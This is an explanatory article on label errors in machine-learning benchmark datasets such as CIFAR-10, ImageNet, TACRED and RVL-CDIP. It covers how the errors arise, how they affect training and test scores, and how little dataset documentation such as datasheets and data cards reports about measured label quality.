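# Label errors in benchmark datasets and what dataset documentation can claim

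## Labels, test sets and dataset documentation

A label error is a wrong answer in a dataset used to train or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a photograph of a frog may be labeled "cat", or the key to a multiple-choice question may name the wrong option. These errors are especially harmful in test sets, where the labels determine which responses count as correct. People who publish a dataset often include documentation of its purpose, its contents and how they made it, which others rely on when choosing data. Whether the documentation also gives them reason to trust the labels depends on what its writers checked.

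### Items, labels and scores

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test programs for recognising objects. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, among them airplane, cat, frog and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, who created the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes a version of the files in which each picture takes up 3,073 bytes. One byte is the label, a number from 0 to 9 that gives the picture's class, and the other 3,072 store the colours of its pixels. The picture and its label together make an item. The format does not record who chose the label or how sure that person was.

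A label is wrong when it breaks the dataset's own definitions. According to Krizhevsky, the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither class includes pickup trucks. A pickup labeled "truck" is therefore an error. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes in twenty larger groups, puts mushrooms under "fruit and vegetables". Krizhevsky concedes that a mushroom is neither, but the label is correct because the grouping is the dataset's stated rule. When informed people could apply the definitions to an item and still choose different labels, the case is a disagreement rather than a label error.

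CIFAR-10 has a training set of 50,000 pictures and a test set of 10,000, which contains exactly 1,000 randomly chosen pictures of each class. Developers train a model by showing it the training pictures and adjusting it so that its answers agree more often with the labels. They keep the test set out of training because a model could memorise the answers. After training, they give the model the test pictures without the labels and compare its answers with those labels.

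Tests for language models often look more like school exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students had gathered from free online sources. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, option B, because both ends of the list count. B is the label of this item, and the labels for all the questions form the answer key. The test set holds 14,079 questions. It has no large training set because the models have already learned from a large amount of other text, and they see at most five worked examples before each question. A program records the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

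Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the label. For a test set of $n$ items with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, a model $f$ has the accuracy

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the term in the sum equals 1 if answer and label agree and 0 if they do not. A model that matches 9,000 of the 10,000 test labels in CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 90%. On the exam questions, guessing among four options yields about 25%, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, reached 43.9%. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. The comparison is with $y_i$, the label in the file, and it amounts to a comparison with the truth only as far as the labels are right.

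A benchmark combines a test set with a scoring rule such as accuracy, and researchers use it to compare models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add the condition that a community of researchers has to adopt the combination as its shared framework for comparison.

### Why a test label counts as truth

Researchers often call the labels of a test set its "gold" answers or "ground truth". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the terms for the output a test asks for. The habit arose for practical reasons. Raji and colleagues trace modern benchmarks to the Common Task Framework, a way of organising research that spread through speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s, sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Competitors worked from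 the same public training data and submitted their methods to a referee for scoring. Numerical scores replaced arguments about the merits of theories, and researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Nobody can recheck thousands of items by hand at that pace, so the referee accepts the answer key as correct, and using the same key for everyone makes the scoring at least look fair.

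Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observe that people often consider test labels correct as long as they come from the same distribution as the training data, and they call this a fallacy. If a team labels a large pool of pictures and sets some aside at random for testing, the test set will contain about the same share of labeling mistakes as the rest.

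### The same error in training and in a test

During training, each wrong label shifts the model slightly in the wrong direction. If the errors are scattered, their effects roughly cancel, while those of the correct labels add up. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme case in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled training image, they added 100 with random labels, and a neural network trained on the mixture still exceeded 90% accuracy. A hundred random labels include each of the ten digits about ten times, so adding the correct label brings the right digit to about 11 labels in 101, compared with about 10 for each wrong digit. With enough data, the network can learn from that small difference.

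The network still needs enough correct labels, however, and it needs more as the noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each had 10 random ones beside it, and about 10,000 when each had 50. The experiment added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones, whereas in an ordinary dataset a wrong label replaces a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones.

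Recent work on language models suggests a narrower tolerance. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with a stored answer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and inverted the test results for a share $p$ of the problems. This keeps the average update to the model in the same direction but multiplies its size by $1-2p$ (before a limit that the training method puts on each update), so inverting 20% of the results should shrink it to 60% of its original size. At error rates up to 20%, their main model finished within one percentage point of the same model trained with correct results. The uncertainty is larger than that difference, and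 at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of almost three points.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems with wrong stored answers. Its accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. An earlier study had reported much smaller losses from training on only wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in its data were right.

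The kind of error probably explains part of the gap between these findings, although the tasks and models differed too. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with an inverted result on one pass would usually get a correct one on the next. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's data stayed wrong throughout, as they do in a published dataset. Zhu and Kang also corrected a sample of human-made errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate. A model can therefore learn despite some wrong training labels, but they may make it less accurate, especially when the errors are persistent.

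A model's answers on a test set are scored against the labels, and errors in those labels do not cancel out. If a picture of a frog is labelled "cat", a model that answers "frog" is marked wrong. Guo (2026) points out in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that this happens to model after model for as long as the label stays in place. A model that answers "cat" gets a point for a wrong answer. If 30 labels in a test of 1,000 items are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 97%, and it would have to reproduce all 30 errors to score 100%. A larger test with the same share of wrong labels reduces the effect of chance on the score, but a model that answers every item correctly still loses three percentage points.

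Northcutt et al. distinguish "original accuracy", which uses the labels as published, from "corrected accuracy", which is measured after people have corrected the known label errors and removed items for which no single correction was possible. Practitioners want corrected accuracy but normally see only original accuracy. The distinction also matters for the evidence that models tolerate wrong training labels, because Rolnick et al. and Plesner et al. measured that tolerance using test labels and checks they assumed were error-free.

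### Documentation and provenance

Dataset documentation is a structured account of what a dataset is for, what it contains, how its creators made it, how others should use it and who maintains it. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Creators are meant to read the questions before collecting any data and answer them by hand, in their own words, so that they reflect on their choices while they can still change them. Datasheets also aim to give later users enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Related formats include the template in *Data Cards* (2022).

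Provenance is the record of where data and labels came from and what people have done to them since. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, and Krizhevsky credits Sivan Sabato with a file that traces each CIFAR-100 picture to its place there. The *Data Cards* template has a section where creators give the source and dates for each method of collection, and the methods listed include "Taken from other existing datasets" and "Unknown". Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks, report that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom benchmark data was created. A stated origin can also be false. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French and traced some text described as the work of native speakers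 to machine translation from English.

### What an account of the process leaves open

Most of this information describes how a dataset was made, and even a complete and honest account of that process may not reveal errors in the resulting labels. Suppose a datasheet truthfully states that three people labelled every picture with one of two classes and that the majority decided. If each person mislabels 5% of the pictures and their mistakes are independent, the majority label will be wrong on about 0.7%. If all three misread the instructions in the same way and so mislabel the same 5%, the majority label will be wrong on 5%. The datasheet's statement would be the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check the labels.

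Gebru and colleagues based the dataset datasheet on the sheet that comes with an electronic component, which they describe as giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their summary of what a dataset's sheet should document includes recommended uses but not test results. They acknowledge that datasheets do not serve as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition", or as a tool for tracking provenance or versions. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) object that both datasheets and the information that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference requires with dataset papers are largely descriptive and do not measure quality.

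Some documentation still makes claims about label quality. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, credits CIFAR-10 with "more reliable labels" than the Tiny Images collection. That may well be true, but users cannot learn from a comparison with a worse dataset how many of the 10,000 test labels are wrong. A description of the labeling process is still useful, because careful methods make errors less likely and an auditor can use the description as a starting point. Users can also form an expectation about the error rate from it, which a check of the labels may then confirm or overturn.

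Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The ten included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the large image dataset ImageNet, which Rolnick and colleagues had used on the assumption that the test labels were free of errors. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a much higher figure on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, its page for a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In June 2026 it released an update "addressing errors in 42% of problems". The same page describes the problems as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians", and there is no reason to doubt that they were. The two percentages come from different methods and very different material, and neither is an estimate for datasets in general.

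## What dataset documentation records about label errors

Epoch AI makes two statements about FrontierMath that rest on different kinds of evidence. It says that expert mathematicians crafted and vetted the problems, which is a claim about process. It also says that an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This is a claim about measured quality, and Epoch AI could make it only after somebody had rechecked the finished problems. A third kind of claim in documentation concerns fitness for a use, such as that a dataset is suitable for comparing models or unsuitable for police work.

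### What each format asks

The datasheet template by Gebru and colleagues includes a question about errors in its composition section: "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" Dataset creators who answer yes should add a description. Other questions cover how they labelled the data, whether they kept the raw version, and, if they inferred some of the data from other data, whether and how anyone verified it. The maintenance questions cover whether an erratum exists, whether anyone will correct labelling errors, and how users will hear about the corrections. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, but a creator can answer all of them without having checked any finished labels, and none calls for an error rate.

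Data Statements, a format that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed for language data in 2018, require information on the variety of language and the demographics of the speakers, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Winata and colleagues add that the format draws attention to the background of the annotators, the people who assign the labels. That can help a user guess where errors might lie, for example if the annotators did not speak the dialect they were labelling. The Dataset Nutrition Label, also from 2018, by Sarah Holland and colleagues, gives quantitative information, such as how often each value of a variable occurs and which values occur together. These figures are based on the existing labels, so for the CIFAR-10 test set they would show 1,000 pictures in each class regardless of how many were mislabelled.

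The *Data Cards* template covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Its designers developed it with 12 teams at a large technology company and also ran studies with people who create, use or review datasets. Participants said that "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts, so *Data Cards* treats a clear statement of uncertainty as a strength of the documentation. Readers should be able to tell whether information is missing because it is secret or because nobody has it. Participants quickly gave examples of bad documentation but could not name an excellent one.

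Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, provides a template for the "dataset card" that introduces each dataset. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) lists the template's five sections and 17 suggested subsections. The "Annotations" subsection is for the labelling process, the tools and the annotators. The "Other Known Limitations" subsection gives as an example annotation artifacts, which are patterns that the labelling itself leaves in the data. A creator could report label errors there, but no subsection is reserved for them.

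Croissant is a newer, machine-readable format. According to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), its current version, 1.1, has 30 fields, of which ten hold basic facts such as the name and licence and twenty cover responsible AI. Several of the responsible AI fields concern labels: the annotation method, the platform, the number of labels per item, annotator demographics, any machine tools, and an analysis of annotation quality. Croissant has no separate field for a label error rate, but an author who had measured one could report it in the analysis field.

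NeurIPS required dataset papers to include Croissant metadata in 2025, and Arda and colleagues report that for 2026 it also requires the responsible-AI information. Other conferences required less when Winata and colleagues reviewed their rules in mid-2025. ICML and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, required no datasheet or checklist with dataset papers. The main language-processing conferences encouraged such forms, while the main computer-vision conferences did not promote them. Interspeech, a speech conference, had a checklist that included the distribution of labels. Winata and colleagues complain that authors often answer vaguely and that reviewers lack the time or guidance to use the answers.

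In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych found that existing documentation templates, such as datasheets, nutrition labels, data statements and data cards, mostly cover bias, annotators' backgrounds, intended use, origin and general statistics. They found no checklist devoted to managing annotation quality as a whole.

### Weak and strong answers

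Gebru and colleagues tried out their datasheet questions by answering them for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs used to test whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person. Their answer on errors is fairly strong. It refers readers to a web page that lists a few wrongly matched pairs and other known labelling errors, and it notes that further labels could be wrong because the names come from news captions, which may themselves be wrong. The maintenance section gives the location of the errata and describes how users can hear about changes. But the datasheet gives no error rate, and because the listed errors are only those that somebody noticed, users cannot tell how many more a systematic search would find.

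Useful information about errors may also appear in the answer to another question. The same paper includes a datasheet for a collection of film reviews whose positive and negative labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. In the answer on preprocessing, Gebru and colleagues mention that the program that read the ratings occasionally missed half stars, which affected the labelling of negative reviews. A user who knows this can search for the affected reviews.

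Statements about errors in dataset documentation are often true but uninformative. Yang and colleagues collected typical statements from the limitations part of Hugging Face cards, including a warning to expect "a number of errors, omissions and inconsistencies". That would apply to almost any large dataset, and it gives users no idea how many errors there are or where to look. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) quotes another example, from the datasheet of DynaSent, a benchmark for recognising positive and negative opinions. Its creators answered the question of whether there is an erratum with "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary". Peng and colleagues were looking for information that software engineers could build on, and they counted only the first half of the reply because the second half was a promise with no guarantee.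 The first half is little help in judging label quality, because a new dataset has no erratum whether 1% or 20% of its labels are wrong.

A better answer than any of these would include the result of a check. For example, creators could write that two people who had not labelled the data reviewed 500 randomly chosen test items against the published definitions and judged 30 labels wrong. A user could then estimate an error rate of 6%, plus or minus roughly two percentage points, and could repeat the check.

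### What creators report

Klie and colleagues read 591 papers from leading language-processing venues that introduced text datasets. They found the papers through Papers With Code, a website that listed datasets with their papers. In 314 of the papers, people had labelled, written or checked some of the data. Of those, 18% gave an error rate and 52% gave a figure for agreement, which measures how consistently different people label the same items. Agreement is easier to measure because it does not require a correct answer to compare with, but for the same reason it cannot replace an error rate.

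If several people label each item, the creators also have to turn their choices into one final label, a step known as adjudication. They might take the majority's choice or ask an expert to decide. Klie and colleagues could not find a clear account of this step in 46% of the datasets where it applied. Of the papers with manual annotation, 60% reported what the annotators had been told to do, by describing the labelling scheme, showing the interface or publishing the guidelines.

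Klie and colleagues also gave each paper an overall grade. They rated about 30% "subpar", meaning that the paper reported no agreement, validation, inspection, error rate or other quality control beyond, at most, combining several people's labels. About 45% were sufficient and 25% excellent. A single researcher assigned the grades, although he went over the papers several times. The sample favours popular datasets from selective venues, so Klie and colleagues suspect that quality control is worse across datasets in general. But they could grade only what the papers reported, and some dataset creators probably made checks that they didn't mention. A user who has only the paper cannot tell whether unreported checks took place.

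Checks were much rarer where no person had done the labelling. In 293 of the papers, the creators had gathered labels from existing sources or generated them with a program, and only 16 of these papers reported that people had validated the labels. Ten of the 16 gave error rates, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%.

Creators who did measure errors usually checked few items. Klie and colleagues recorded 80 error rates, 64 of which came from a sample of the data. The median sample had 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many creators had picked a round number. The median error rate was 6%, which is 12 wrong labels in a sample of 200. If the sample is random, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and reporting the margin of error.

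TACRED is a dataset for recognising how two things named in a sentence are related. During its creation, crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, validated a quarter of the labels. The creators then inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. Another team later went through the entire dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues present the case as a lesson about sample size, but chance cannot account for such a gap. At the later rate, 300 random items would contain about 72 errors, and the creators found about 20. Either the creators' sample was unrepresentative or, perhaps more likely, the two teams judged the labels by different standards, which a larger sample would not have fixed. A stated error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the documentation also explains who checked the labels and what they counted as wrong.

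Dataset cards tend to contain even less about labels than papers do. In July 2022, 71.52% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had no card or an empty one, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023). In a random sample of 321 non-empty cards, only 12% identified the annotators and 18% the people behind the source data. The section on considerations for using the data, where limitations belong, had content in 9% of them.

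Yang and colleagues examined all 7,433 non-empty dataset cards they found in March 2023. These covered 30.9% of the datasets on the platform but 95% of the downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% among those that nobody had downloaded. A program counted a section as filled in if it found the section's title with some text beneath it, so these percentages show only that the creators had written something in each section. Even in the top 100, the section on considerations, which covers limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text.

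More recent counts show similar gaps. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, collected 6,481 Hugging Face data cards in August 2025, all for datasets with an associated paper. More popular datasets again had more complete cards. Datasets with crowdsourced annotation, where users have particular reason to want details of the labelling, tended to have less complete cards. The correlation was −0.384, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfectly inverse one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because large groups of workers are hard to coordinate and supervise, but they did not test that explanation.

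Arda and colleagues searched 602 dataset papers for the information that belongs in Croissant's fields. Most of the papers were for popular datasets. A language model extracted the information from all of them, and people checked its entries for 102. The table gives the share of papers that contained each kind of information.

| Information in the paper | Kind of claim | 102 papers with human checks | 500 papers read only by a model |
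|---|---|---|---|
| Method of annotation | Process | 93% | 85% |
| Number of labels per item | Process | 57% | 41% |
| Analysis of annotation quality | Measured quality | 67% | 43% |
| Known limitations | Fitness for a use | 95% | 90% |
| Intended uses | Fitness for a use | 100% | 100% |

The figures for quality analysis are higher than Klie and colleagues' 18%, but they measure something broader. An analysis of annotation quality may consist only of an agreement score, which doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. The people who checked the entries also disagreed more often about this field than about most others, so the 67% is uncertain. The figures apply only to the papers, and some dataset creators may have put the missing information on a dataset card.

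*VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical imaging datasets, including the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, at 25% for documentation of quality and 8% for provenance. The paper was proposing its own standard, and the scores partly reflect where the information was kept. For two of the datasets, agreement figures had appeared in papers or could be computed from the raw annotations, but the datasets did not include them in a structured file.

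### How errors affect each kind of claim

Documentation's claims about process still have value, even if label errors are common in well-documented datasets. TACRED's creators did have a quarter of the labels validated, and the later count of errors does not make that statement false. The count does give readers less reason to infer from a careful process that the labels are correct.

Winata and colleagues had experts read 100 dataset papers submitted to NeurIPS and record, among other things, how each dataset's creators had obtained their labels. A second expert reviewed every record. When Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 of the resulting annotations with the help of a language model's answers, they found that 26% were still wrong. A datasheet for these annotations could truthfully have listed expert labelling and expert review. This small sample from one difficult reading task does not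 show that such reviews are useless, and the error rate might have been higher without the second expert. But Klie and colleagues note that few studies have measured how much each recommended method improves quality. Users therefore cannot reliably estimate an error rate from a list of methods.

A creator who reports a measured error rate of 6% has already acknowledged that there are errors. Finding more of them contradicts the claim only if the total falls outside the margin of error, or if the original check used a poor sample or lax standards. Pervasive errors are a greater problem for unmeasured claims about quality, such as calling the labels "gold". Among creators who checked their labels and reported the result, the median error rate was 6%, and Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets. Neither figure is a safe estimate for any particular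 dataset, and creators with embarrassing results may have left them out of their papers. Still, a user who knows nothing else about a dataset would do better to expect a few percent of wrong labels than none.

Whether label errors undermine a claim that a dataset is fit for a purpose depends on the purpose. A test set with 6% wrong labels is poorly suited to comparing models that already score close to 94%, but it might still distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that is guessing. In a training set, the same share of errors may do little harm if they are scattered.

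Dataset creators make claims about use far more often than they supply the evidence for judging them. In the survey by Arda and colleagues, every paper stated the intended uses, but a third of the papers with human checks and more than half of the others contained no analysis of annotation quality. Warnings against a use, however, can be sound without an error rate. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild advises against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. The datasheet for the film reviews advises against using systems trained on them for consequential decisions about people without further verification.

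### Disclosure and what nobody has measured

Defenders of datasheets can reply that this asks too much, because a datasheet discloses what the creators know about a dataset and does not guarantee that the labels are right. Gebru and colleagues deny that a datasheet proves what a dataset contains. By that standard, their datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild is adequate. Users can learn from it that some labels are wrong, how more errors could have got in, and where the maintainers post corrections. Finding more errors would add to this account without refuting it.

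Dataset creators can disclose only what they know, and if nobody has measured the label errors, there is no error rate to disclose. A creator who never checked a label can truthfully report no known errors, and so can one who checked 5,000 labels and found nothing wrong. Of the papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues read, 82% gave no error rate, either because nobody had measured one or because the creators did not disclose it.

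Creators also have reasons not to look for label errors. Inspecting finished labels takes time and money that could go into labelling more items. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that writing a datasheet is extra work and that its contents may expose an organisation to legal risk. When they tested early versions of their questions with product teams at two technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. Teams may be similarly reluctant to answer questions about errors, although nobody seems to have tested this.

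Automatic documentation does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues' system can fill gaps in a data card with material adapted from the cards of similar datasets. This may produce a sensible general description, but an error rate from one dataset is not a measurement of another. Arda and colleagues instead require a field to stay empty if the paper does not contain the information. In the papers with human checks, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries were empty for that reason. Leaving a field empty avoids inventing information, but a reader still cannot tell whether the creators skipped the check or left out the result.

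Creators who have not measured label errors can say so with no extra work, for example by writing "We have not checked the final labels." Participants in the *Data Cards* studies wanted to see this sort of known unknown. The statement would also warn users not to take the absence of reported errors as evidence that the labels are correct. The datasheet's question on errors allows such an answer but does not require it, and creators may skip any question they consider inapplicable.

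## How wrong labels get into a dataset

ImageNet's creators checked the finished labels on 1,500 test pictures and found 5 wrong, or 0.3% (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labelled ImageNet's validation set from scratch and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. The validation set is a second batch of held-back pictures, split at random from the same pool as the test pictures, so the gap is too large for chance. As with the two error counts for TACRED, it probably reflects different standards. The original procedure never required anyone to consider which of ImageNet's classes fitted a picture best.

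### Searching for a class and confirming it

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The competition version has 1,000 classes. To find pictures for a class such as "whippet", the creators entered its name and synonyms into several image search engines. They added broader terms ("whippet dog") to get more results and repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. Each picture's proposed label was therefore the class they were searching for when they found it.

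Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures. They selected the pictures that contained an object of that class, ignoring anything else in view. Several workers voted on each picture. Because people agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats, the creators first collected at least ten votes on a sample from each class and used these to decide how much agreement to require for that class. A picture with a convincing majority entered the dataset under its proposed label. Workers could reject that label but not suggest a better one.

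Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of ImageNet's faults to asking workers whether a picture matched a given label without telling them what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker shown a terrier with the name of one breed has little reason to reject it without knowing about the other 23. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers the same question about 10,000 validation pictures, with about 14 possible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers selected another label at least as often as the original one. They selected far fewer labels when they could compare the candidates side by side.

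The workers' votes often did not distinguish a right label from a wrong one, and in those cases the label's accuracy depended on the search result. This does not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong, since the search engine may have returned the right image and some pictures show several objects.

More votes would not have helped much where the workers shared a misconception. Volkov and colleagues found a picture of a sidewinder, an American snake, labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two species look almost identical to non-experts, and the team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Other errors took no expertise to spot, such as a picture of a suspension bridge labelled "pier".

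### Labels taken over from other records

Dataset creators can save the cost of labelling by using existing records. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages by document type, has 400,000 pages in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and budget. The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents made public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies, and the category labels come from the archive's tags. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found no record of who assigned the tags, although the evidence points to staff at the library that hosted the documents. The researchers who built RVL-CDIP in 2015 chose the categories partly because each had at least 25,000 examples. They warned of "missing or erroneous tags" but published no definitions of the categories.

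Larson and Leach had to define the categories before they could count errors. They read 1,000 pages from each category and, where the archive was inconsistent, looked at which practice was more common. Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so they assigned cheques to budget and counted any cheque labelled "invoice" as an error. Their overall error rate of about 10.5% depends in part on such decisions. The line between letters and memos, which they admit is often unclear, matters even more, since 84% of the 3,878 letters they relabelled became memos.

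Other labels would be wrong under almost any definition of the categories. The archive contains placeholder pages with the text "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which belong to none of the 16 categories. Larson and Leach found the phrase "image not available" on 494 pages, and 375 of these were labeled "advertisement".

### Labels assigned by a rule or a model

A rule can label millions of items without anyone looking at them. 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, labels each picture with the search term that found it, without human checks. Russakovsky and colleagues report many errors in the collection and say these make it less suitable for evaluation.

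Rules can also extract the wrong answer from a correct source. Solutions to mathematics problems often put the final result in a box, so a program can build an answer key by copying the contents of the last box. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an item for which this method produced the answer 12, which was only an operand in the solution. A reviewer who checked the worked solution but not the extracted key would miss the error.

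Models that assign labels can repeat errors in their training data. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on RVL-CDIP's original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 that had other labels in the dataset. A creator who used one of these classifiers to label new documents would make the error more consistent than it was in the archive, and comparing the labels from several of them would not reveal it.

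A model with different training may correct some human errors while adding its own. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult ImageNet pictures where labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, differed from those of their trained annotators. On review, the annotators accepted the model's label or added it to their own in about half the cases. They rejected it in the rest, so using the model's labels throughout would have introduced many new errors.

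### Classes that overlap

Careful labelling cannot fully make up for badly defined classes. Russakovsky and colleagues chose ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that none was a subclass of another in WordNet, but some still overlapped in practice. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that one term can belong to several WordNet entries, and some of these became separate ImageNet classes. Tsipras and colleagues mention the pairs "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", and "rifle" and "assault rifle". For "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", labellers had even received overlapping Wikipedia links.

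Tsipras and colleagues found that no model they examined did much better than chance at telling apart the most confusing pairs of classes. They suspect that the search engines mixed up pictures of the two classes and the workers could not separate them. But if both definitions fit a picture, neither label is wrong by the dataset's own rules, and the fault lies in having two classes.

Definitions are also hard to complete in advance. Volkov and colleagues had studied ImageNet's known problems before they started and expected to write reliable guidelines. But their annotators kept running into new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and the team had to revise class definitions repeatedly during labelling.

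### Keeping the items that models fail

A benchmark can have a much higher rate of label errors than the pool researchers drew its items from. When the best models score close to 100% on an old test, researchers often build a harder one from items that models still get wrong. Some of those items are hard, but others have a wrong label, so a model's correct answer is marked wrong.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 items and 5% of the labels are wrong. Models fail 90% of the 500 mislabelled items and 5% of the 9,500 others. A filter that keeps only the failures then keeps 450 mislabelled items and 475 correctly labelled ones, so about 49% of the new benchmark is mislabelled. In general, the error rate after filtering is

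$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f},$$

where $\pi$ is the error rate in the pool, $c$ the share of mislabelled items that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of all items that it keeps. Here that is $0.05 \times 0.9 / 0.0925$, or about 0.49. With stronger models that failed only 1% of the correctly labelled items, the filter would keep 95 of those alongside the 450 errors, and the error rate would rise to 83%.

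Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, using 66 classifiers as the filter. Guo checked the original labels mainly against a relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators drew a box around every object that stood out. A label counted as wrong if no box contained an object of its class or an equivalent one. Guo excluded the 2% of pictures the annotators were unsure about.

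| Pictures kept | Number | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers fail | 7,303 | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 5,735 | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 1,892 | 61% |

For a second relabelling, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) asked people to accept or reject classes that models proposed for each picture. The error rates are even higher by these labels, at 15.7% for the whole set and 69% for the pictures that all 66 classifiers fail on. The two relabellings disagree for 14% of pictures about whether the original label is right, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both show a much higher error rate among the pictures that all the classifiers fail on.

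A picture that every model gets wrong may still have a correct label. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) had already found that all the models it tested failed on 11.5% of the validation pictures, and label errors did not account for all of them. In Guo's strictest selection, another 26% of the pictures have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and a model may have predicted a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognises, which is what the creator of a hard benchmark would be looking for.

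Guo found that each time a stricter filter halves the number of pictures, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. This rule predicted the results for two other families of models on the same pictures with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less reliable on new pictures. In ImageNet-V2, a later set collected the same way as ImageNet, 67% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers failed on were mislabelled, while the rule predicted 46%.

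### ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of 10,980 pictures that CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Its creators removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty.

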